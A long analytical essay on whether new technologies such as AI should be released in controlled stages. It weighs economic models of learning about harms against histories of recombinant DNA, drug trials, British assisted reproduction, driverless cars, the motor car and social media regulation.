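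In this model, small stages don't help people learn about the technology. They only limit how many sectors are stuck with it if it turns out to be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman justify this assumption about learning by saying that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early use might speed up learning.

### If only use reveals danger

Gans (2024) made the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. His model has two periods, and a harm can come to light in the first only if people use the technology. If a tenth of the economy adopts it, a harm that exists has a one in ten chance of coming to light before the second period.

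Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit worth 1 in each period, but there is a one in three chance that the technology is harmful and also does damage worth 4. Adopting it everywhere in the first period then has an expected loss of one third (1 − 4/3), but it also shows whether the technology is harmful. If it is, people drop it. If it isn't, which has a two in three chance, they keep it and gain 1 in the second period. Ignoring any discount for the future, the expected second-period gain of two thirds outweighs the first-period loss, so it is worth adopting the technology to find out whether it is harmful, even though it looks bad on current evidence.

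If people cannot drop the technology, the same decision is a mistake because it loses a third in each period. Partial adoption in the first period can still be worthwhile if the chance of harm is lower.

Gans compared the best amount of early adoption with what it would be if people could learn nothing. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology on current evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

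| How people learn of a harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; some pessimists should speed up |
| In a laboratory, or as time passes | No change | Optimists should slow down; no change for pessimists |

In Gans's model, when adoption is reversible and use reveals harm, it is best to adopt everywhere at once or not at all, because each extra user adds as much information as the last. Yet *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, his Project Syndicate article for general readers, recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. That advice is sensible, but it follows from worries about irreversibility, not from the simplest version of his model.

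He thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as medicines, which behave in use much as they do in tests, but less well for AI that changes people's behaviour. A short trial in schools might show that generative AI makes pupils harder to assess and less motivated, but miss the benefits of personal tuition over several years.

OpenAI's strategy combines early release with building society's defences, and Gans's model also implies a tension between the two. Better defences make a technology more worth adopting for its own sake. But they also reduce the damage an undiscovered harm would do, so when a harm is reversible and can be discovered only through use, there is less reason to adopt the technology quickly to learn about it.

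### If a small test reveals most of it

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume that people learn through use, but in their model the first few users reveal the most. For instance, testing with a quarter of the people needed for a certain answer might give a 50 per cent chance of getting one. If the expected harm is low, it is still best to release the system to everyone immediately. If it is high, it is best to test the system on a limited group, then either expand access or withdraw the system. The group should be larger when the answer would be more valuable later, and smaller when each tester exposes society to more harm.

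A developer left to itself will make the test too large or skip it. It bears only part of the harm to the public, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is also more optimistic than the public about the risks.

The usual remedy in economics is to make developers pay for the damage they do. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, that works if everyone agrees about the risk, but a developer that thinks disaster is impossible will not be deterred by having to pay for one. An upfront tax could correct for the developer's optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and a developer could claim to be pessimistic to reduce its tax. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator cap the number of testers and then use the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal.

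The first version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) instead found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was sufficient, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The later argument for approval is persuasive if developers are overconfident. But it measures success by the regulator's own beliefs about the risk, so it cannot show that approval works well when those beliefs are wrong.

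It also requires that someone can withdraw the system. If nobody can, a test has no value in the model, and the regulator has to either allow the release or forbid it. Guerreiro and colleagues give Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited test. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group before any wider release. This resembles the limited test they propose, but no regulator set the size of the group.

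### The cost of waiting

Waiting can also lead to deaths. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

Researchers ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly people would adopt autonomous cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The difference was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Kalra told Fronteras Desk, for *Waiting For Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives*, that the difference sometimes reached half a million lives.

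Replacing human drivers with slightly better automated ones saves some of those lives. Learning saves others, because cars already on the road can improve sooner, as RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains. Kalra and Groves, like Gans, were therefore counting on use to produce knowledge that people could not get by waiting.

The result is hard to apply to AI in general. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans every year, so a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than they are has an obvious benefit. Most uses of a chatbot have no comparable death rate to reduce. The policy would be hard to follow even for cars, because Kalra's earlier work shows that confirming a 10 per cent improvement in the death rate would take billions of miles of driving.

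Early release could also backfire, because a developer has to survive its early mistakes to learn from them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that if a car that was not quite ready crashed, the public reaction could stop the whole industry.

### Which assumption decides

Whether people can reverse course matters in all three economic models. Even in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if every sector could switch back, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old. But how large the first stage should be depends on how quickly evidence of harm builds up as the number of users grows, not on reversibility.

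For faults that affect individual users at random, the rule of three supports Guerreiro and colleagues. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 will probably appear among the first 30,000 users. Adding another 100 million would harm many more people and provide almost no further information about whether the harm exists. A developer needs millions of users only if it wants to find harms that affect fewer than about one user in a million. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. OpenAI could have discovered most of the common faults with a small fraction of those users, so the need to learn about such faults cannot justify a release on that scale.

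For harms that depend on many people using a system, such as voters' loss of trust in genuine recordings, Gans is right that only wide use will produce the evidence. But these harms are also among the hardest to undo, and his model implies that most people who favour adoption should slow down in such cases.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) modeled a technology where both use and time produce evidence, and some side effects appear only after enough of both. They assumed that the technology cannot be scaled back, and that the company may know more than the regulator while caring less about harm to others. They proved that the best guarantee against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

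The company can go slower than the cap, and in this model it does so only when caution also benefits the public, for example when it has private evidence of danger. The regulator never has a reason to switch policies partway through. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the result still holds when waiting is more valuable because people use the extra time to build defences.

The proof does not establish how high the cap should be. The regulator has to set the cap at the point where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, which requires an estimate of the danger. Croy's objection to Collingridge applies here too, although with an adaptive cap the regulator can at least start with a poor estimate and improve it.

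It also matters what a cap limits. Acemoglu and Lensman ask how many people or sectors should use a technology, as does Gans, whereas iterative deployment mainly controls how capable each new system is. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for either, since their cap can cover development as well as use. If a regulator limited only the number of users, a company could keep building stronger models for internal use, and the first public stage might begin with a system far more capable than the last one people had learned from.

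## What happened when other technologies were introduced under staged rules?

The economic models assume that whoever sets a limit can enforce it. In practice, someone has to write the rules for each stage, notice when a trial goes wrong and stop people from skipping ahead. Recombinant DNA research, new medicines, assisted reproduction in Britain and driverless cars all had staged rules, but very different people were in charge.

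### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different species, often so that bacteria will copy them. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned to object, because the virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably and might cause cancer in people. Berg dropped the experiment a few months later (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

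By 1973 other scientists were splicing genes in bacteria, and the worry returned. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a type of drug resistance they did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. The pause was voluntary, but Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for an American bioethics commission, found no known violation.

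In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with the strictest barriers at the start. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and expected to move them up or down with experience. They wanted scientists to put off a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

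In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned this advice into rules. Its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) applied to the research it supported, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. A P1 laboratory was much like a hospital microbiology laboratory. At P2, scientists carried out certain operations inside safety cabinets. At P3, air flowed into the laboratory but not out, and at P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

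The guidelines also required biological containment, which Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, considered a major advance from Asilomar. For riskier experiments, scientists had to use bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory, for example because they needed nutrients that are scarce in nature. The aim was to make any escape harmless, since escaped microbes can't be recalled.

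NIH could enforce its rules by withholding money, and each university had a committee to check the work. Cook-Deegan found two real breaches. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat genes using a plasmid that NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. One researcher destroyed his bacteria after his head of department spoke to NIH, but the public learned of the breach only six months later, from a journalist. The plasmid turned out to be safer than the certified ones.

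The second breach was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants. The case led NIH's advisory committee to start reviewing proposed gene therapies before doctors tried them on patients.

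### The citizens' review in Cambridge

In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked why anyone would do such work in one of the country's most densely populated cities. That July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published by a left-wing group of scientists that had raised the alarm. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

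The council also asked for a review board. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager rejected the idea of combining supporters and opponents of the research with a few neutral citizens. He chose residents who, according to Talbot, knew nothing about recombinant DNA beforehand. They included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business.

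After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions. The council agreed, banned P4 work, and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own committees (Scheffler, *Asilomar Goes Underground*, 2025). The National Library of Medicine adds that laboratory technicians had to be represented on the universities' committees.

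The Cambridge review came closer than most staged introductions to meeting van de Poel's conditions. An elected body informed itself, had the power to refuse the next stage, and refused part of it. The review slowed some research. The MIT biologist David Baltimore complained that the city forbade work that NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere.

Cambridge's rules also covered private companies, which NIH's did not. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but neither full chamber voted on any of them. Some Californian firms chose towns with looser rules, but Scheffler found that two of the first biotechnology companies in the Boston area, Biogen and the Genetics Institute, came to prefer Cambridge. The Genetics Institute first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up when residents objected and the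 city considered a ban.

Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it would not accept a full review of its permit every year, because the city could then have closed a site on which the company was about to spend millions of dollars. Cambridge settled for an annual inspection. Investors want assurance that a decision will stand, which conflicts with the aim of staged rules to keep it reversible. In June 1982, while Biogen was negotiating for a larger plant, one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president later took water samples from the sewers.

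### Relaxing the rules

NIH began to relax its guidelines within three years. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some entirely. It also let anyone propose changes, which the advisory committee would discuss in public. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months.

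In January 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with that strain, which scientists used in about 80 per cent of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. Talbot, who worked for NIH, concluded that scientists had at first overestimated the hazards.

If he was right, there was little harm for the rules to prevent. The case is good evidence that a regulator can start with strict rules and loosen them as it learns, which critics of precaution often doubt. But it is weak evidence that staging can contain a serious danger, because no one can tell how much of the safety came from the containment and how much from the bacteria being harmless.

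The organisers of Asilomar also chose which dangers to discuss. Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of biological weapons, although he thought recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for making them. One working group had written a call for an international ban on such weapons, but the organisers left it out of their statement. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a weapons programme that used recombinant DNA. Nobody from Science for the People attended, but the group had sent a letter, which one organiser said most people read and threw away.

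A non-scientist who took part in the 1975 Asilomar conference brought many of its leaders back together 25 years later. They agreed that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers limited it to safety, he writes in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). They were probably right that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement in the few days available. But the participants can claim success only on safety, and the rules they inspired did nothing about a government that wanted to cause harm.

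In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy was scientists' claim to govern themselves, rather than any particular rule. The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting seem to have accepted some of the criticism. They invited a much more varied group of over 300 people and put biological weapons on the agenda, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

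### Medicines

The American rules for new medicines followed two disasters. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide, made by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal inspectors recovered most of the unused stock, but they had legal grounds to seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it.

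Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe defects, especially of the limbs, in about 10,000 babies worldwide before companies began to withdraw it in late 1961. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. But the American distributor had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials. The doctors gave them to some 20,000 patients, often without telling them that the drug was experimental.

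The 1938 law controlled the sale of drugs but not the trials that came before it. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA power over trials, required researchers to obtain patients' consent in most cases, and made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

American regulations now describe three phases of drug trials before approval. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, and researchers look mainly for side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and tests whether the drug seems to work. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people and weighs benefits against risks. An ethics committee can refuse to let a trial begin, and the FDA can halt one at any time. But harms as rare as RotaShield's may appear only after approval.

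Even a very small trial can move too fast. In March 2006 six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. Staff gave it to the men one after another, about ten minutes apart. The first serious symptoms appeared within about 90 minutes, after all six had received it. Their immune systems overreacted violently and several organs failed. All of them survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

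If the staff had waited a day after the first dose, they would probably have harmed one man instead of six. An expert group set up by the British government recommended leaving time between the first volunteers, and European regulators adopted similar guidance in 2007. The trial also relied on earlier tests in monkeys that could not have revealed the reaction. Researchers later found that certain immune cells in the monkeys lacked the receptor that TGN1412 activated in people.

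### Assisted reproduction in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in Oldham in July 1978. Britain had no law specifically on IVF. In 1982 the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should be. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, and Parliament adopted both in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) could inspect clinics and refuse or revoke their licences, and creating an embryo outside the body without a licence became a crime.

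By then doctors had been using IVF for more than a decade, so the Act did not stage its introduction, but it did create a way to stage whatever came next. The United States, by contrast, had no body from 1980 that could approve federal funding for IVF research, which amounted to a ban on funding it. Private clinics continued without federal money. According to Cook-Deegan, a congressional office concluded in 1988 that by withholding funding, the government had given up its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices.

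The British system's hardest test was mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria produce energy in cells and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause fatal disease. To prevent a mother from passing them on, doctors can move the parents' main DNA from her fertilised egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria.

The HFEA commissioned several scientific reviews before and after Parliament voted to permit mitochondrial donation in 2015. The regulator allowed clinics to apply in December 2016, licensed one in Newcastle in 2017, and then decided separately on each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight babies to seven women. In the newborns' blood, the share of mitochondrial DNA that was faulty ranged from undetectable to 16 per cent, below the level that usually causes disease. All eight were developing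 normally. But they were still very young, and the girls could pass the donated mitochondria to their own children, so it will take decades to learn about all the effects.

Years earlier, Cook-Deegan had used a similar technique as an example when he warned that it is hard to write a ban that anticipates later uses of a technology. Germany's law against changing inheritable DNA would have stopped a couple from using the technique to have a healthy child. He preferred case-by-case review, which is close to what Britain did for mitochondrial donation.

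In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had, although doctors could already safely prevent a father from passing on the virus. Scientists had no good evidence that editing an embryo was safe for the child, and no regulator had approved the attempt. A third child with edited genes was born later. In 2019 a Chinese court found that He Jiankui and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison.

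Leading scientists had tried to prevent this with the method that had worked in 1974. *Trust in Science* describes how both efforts moved from informal talks to a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then to a larger conference. A voluntary pause probably works better when few people have the skills to break it and all of them depend on the same funders. By 2018 gene editing was cheap and easy enough for many laboratories to use. His punishment may deter others, but the children will carry the changes he made in their cells for life and may pass them on to their own children.

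### Driverless cars

One California agency issues separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a human ready to take over, testing it with nobody at the wheel, and offering it to the public. Another agency decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. The state can suspend a permit, and since 2014 it has required companies to report crashes during testing.

Companies could also avoid a state's rules by testing in another state. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but its software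 never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own system was driving, and the human supervisor was watching a video on her phone.

The investigators mainly blamed the supervisor, but also blamed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber had already stopped putting a second employee in each car. It relied on the supervisor to keep this stage safe, but had not checked closely enough whether a person can stay alert while a machine does nearly all the driving.

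California's own rules did not prevent the next serious failure. In August 2023 state regulators allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to expand its paid driverless service in San Francisco to 24 hours a day. The city's fire chief had objected because the cars kept getting in the way of emergency crews, but the city, unlike Cambridge in 1976, had no power to refuse.

That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Its motor vehicle department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It accused the company of initially showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. The suspension worked as intended, but it depended on officials finding out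 what Cruise had left out. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, expanded more gradually. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 94 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death (about three instead of an expected 50).

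Waymo compares its cars with the average for all human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, including drunk and tired drivers. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. These choices are reasonable, but Waymo made them itself. The company acknowledges that it cannot fully adjust for the time of day and lacks good data for comparing its cars with taxis or with sober, attentive drivers.

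The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made a more independent comparison that left out crashes too minor for most people to report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places between 2021 and 2024, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. For all the crashes counted, the difference ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco, it was 35 per cent fewer.

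The IIHS study covered about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes, enough to make a large overall difference convincing. The mileage is still too low to support a similar conclusion about deaths, since RAND's calculation would require 275 million miles without a death and even Waymo's total is 220.6 million.

### Which conditions held

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Medicines | Assisted reproduction in Britain | Driverless cars |
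|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm shows at small scale | Unknown, because no harm appeared | Yes if it is common and quick | Yes for problems at birth; too early to tell for later ones | Yes for ordinary crashes; deaths need far more miles |
| People can undo it | Not if a microbe escapes, hence the weakened strains | Companies can withdraw a drug, but many injuries are permanent | No | Companies can ground the cars but not reverse an injury |
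| Someone sees it and can act | Yes in funded research; only in some places for companies | Yes in the United States since 1962 | Yes since 1991 | Yes in California if companies report honestly; barely in Arizona in 2018 |
| They act before the next stage | Yes | Usually, but not between the TGN1412 doses | Yes for mitochondrial donation; no for IVF itself | No for Cruise |
| The lesson holds at the next stage | Yes for similar experiments; not for gene therapy | Usually between human trials; not always from animals to people | Partly, so each new technique needs its own review | Partly, because cities and software change |

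Regulators had the most control where they could refuse to approve a stage and see the evidence for themselves, but that control usually ended at a border. Cline treated his patients abroad, and Uber left California for Arizona. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, a founder of Biogen, took gene-cloning experiments to a British military laboratory because he feared that Cambridge's rules would delay them, according to Scheffler. An American doctor carried out part of a mitochondrial donation procedure in Mexico and announced the first birth after such a procedure in 2016, before Britain had licensed a clinic.

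The penalties differed too. Cline's funders and university could punish him because NIH's rules applied to American grant money wherever he spent it. Uber faced little penalty for leaving California until someone died.

### Survivors and chosen cases

These four technologies probably make staged rules look better than they are, and driverless cars are the clearest example. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that were serious enough to report to the police, but Cruise, unlike Waymo, did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The best evidence on the safety of driverless cars therefore comes from a company that stayed in business and was willing to share its data, so this evidence cannot show how safe the permit system was as a whole.

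A history of drug regulation that begins with the modern trial phases leaves out the deaths that led to them. Anyone judging the strategy should count those deaths, because a society that writes its rules only after a disaster has not kept the early stakes low.

These cases may also have been unusually easy to regulate. A laboratory, drug company, clinic or car operator is easy to identify, and most of the harms were injuries that a doctor or police officer could record. Regulators could make drug companies and clinics wait, because drug companies need approval to sell a drug and clinics need a licence to operate. The list would look less orderly if it included genetically modified crops, which met much more public resistance.

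Some of the bias instead favors caution. If a regulator blocks a useful drug, the people it would have saved don't appear in any record of side effects, so the harm from excessive caution is easy to miss. People also remember disasters better than technologies that spread without staged rules and did little harm.

A better test would compare the same technology with and without staged rules. IVF comes close, because Britain licensed clinics and the United States had no equivalent national authority. Both countries have had many healthy IVF babies. So licensing may have mattered less for the safety of ordinary IVF than for public trust and for giving Parliament a way to consider mitochondrial donation before any British clinic offered it.

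## What happened when exposure was gradual but unmanaged, or sudden?

American clinics offered IVF without a national licensing authority and did little harm, so a technology can sometimes do well when nobody manages its rollout. Cars and social media also spread gradually under little control, but with worse results. Nuclear power companies built plants faster than they could learn from them, while nuclear weapons and genetically modified (GM) food surprised most of the public.

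### The motor car

Americans had decades to get used to the car. In 1900 they had 8,000 registered vehicles, and 36 people died on the roads, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2023* (2025). Its yearly figures add up to nearly 1.5 million deaths by the end of 1965, when Congress had still not set general safety standards for car design.

People did not accept these deaths at first. The historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) how American cities mourned children killed by cars in the early 1920s. In 1923 some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require a device in every car in the city that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers campaigned against the idea and voters rejected it. Over the following years motoring groups persuaded much of the public to blame collisions on reckless drivers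 and on "jaywalkers", a new word for people who crossed the street in the wrong place. Safety campaigns then focused on behaviour, although some engineers already knew how to make crashes less deadly. Ford offered seat belts as an option in 1956, but no federal agency could require them.

The death rate also made it easy to be complacent, because driving kept getting safer per mile while the number of deaths grew.

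| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 2023 | 40,901 | 1.26 |

Between 1961 and 1966 the road death rate rose by 12 per cent and the number of deaths by 40 per cent. In late 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed carmakers for dangerous designs. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate committee. President Johnson signed the first general federal law on vehicle safety in September 1966, and the scandal seems to have done more to persuade Congress to act than the previous million deaths.

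The rate fell by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1966 to 1980. But it had fallen by about 4 per cent a year from 1921 to 1961, without any such law, so comparing the rates before and after the law cannot show that it worked. Other things changed too. In 1974, when fuel was scarce and Congress had imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, the rate dropped by 14 per cent.

Economists have argued about the law's effect for half a century. It led to compulsory features including seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) reported evidence that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He compared the actual death rate with his estimate of what it would have been without the rules. He recalled in Chicago Booth Review (2016) that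 his research assistant could not find any benefit. By his account, the rules protected people inside cars, but more reckless driving killed more people outside them.

*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to other research in which seat belts and the federal standards substantially reduced deaths among occupants. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the rules had mattered, with little or no sign of extra risk-taking. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering improvements appeared to far outweigh it. Most of the early tests found at least some extra risk-taking, according to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), but those tests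 used aggregate data, which are of little use for understanding how individual drivers behave.

The law probably saved many lives, then, but fewer than engineers would have predicted by assuming that drivers would not change their behaviour. The federal road safety agency later estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. That total includes lives saved by features that carmakers would have introduced anyway, and the agency was judging its own rules.

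Long exposure to cars taught Americans to improve roads, driving habits and emergency care before 1966, which is the kind of adaptation that supporters of gradual release hope for. But the same exposure also made tens of thousands of deaths a year seem a normal part of travel, a failure known as normalisation. Although the harm was visible and countable from the beginning, nobody with power over the design of cars had the job of reducing it until 1966.

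### Social media

Facebook started in 2004 and reached American colleges one after another before opening to the general public in 2006, according to the American Economic Association. A researcher might have designed a similar rollout, but the company was building a business, and nobody was using the stages to look for harm.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used student surveys from the years when Facebook was spreading across colleges to compare those that had just received it with those that had not. Facebook's arrival made students' mental health worse, probably because they compared themselves unfavourably with others, and more of them said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The harm could have been measured while the service was still small, but the study appeared 16 years after Facebook had opened to everyone.

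An earlier warning might not have settled much. Facebook in 2005 had no "like" button, smartphone app or automatic news feed, so its effects on college students were uncertain evidence of how later versions would affect twelve-year-olds. Even now researchers disagree about the size of the harm. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews of the research find only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. Small average effects can hide serious harm to some users, and mass adoption has made the averages harder to interpret because few teenagers who don't use social media remain for comparison. The share of American adults using it rose from 5 per cent in 2005 to 79 per cent in 2019.

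The companies had the best information about what was happening. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) describes testimony by Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, at a federal trial in California in August 2026. He testified that internal research showed young users having harmful experiences at rates well above those the company disclosed. An internal document showed that only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature the head of Instagram had publicly promoted. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, denied the states' allegations but settled during the trial's second week.

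The settlement was worth up to about $18 billion, some of it tied to similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction case*). Meta also agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent removes the limits. The agreement still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it. Meta could have tested such limits at a few colleges in 2005. Twenty years later, it had to change products that teenagers organised their social lives around and that earned it a lot from advertising.

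### Australia's age limit

Governments were slow to act too. Australia's parliament passed the first national age limit of its kind in November 2024. The law, which requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, took effect on 10 December 2025, 19 years after Facebook opened to the public. By then, 96 per cent of Australians aged 10 to 15 used social media, according to a government-commissioned study cited in *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026).

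The law is an attempt to introduce stages after the fact, by age. It is meant to give children more time to develop digital skills and resilience before they face the risks of having an account, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report from the country's online safety regulator. Some opponents think it will do the reverse. The mother of one teenage campaigner told reporters that the ban would leave young people ignorant of online dangers and how to deal with them, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*. Both sides want children to be resilient but disagree about whether waiting or practice will make them so.

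Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports much less change in a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, taken before the limit and again about three months after it. The proportion with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The proportion who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, since children can borrow someone else's account or watch many videos without logging in.

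Most of the children who kept their accounts did not need technical tricks to do so. About half said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18 per cent said that it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37 per cent had listed their age as 16 or over. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. Worryingly, the proportion of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 per cent, so the limit may have made some use less visible to parents.

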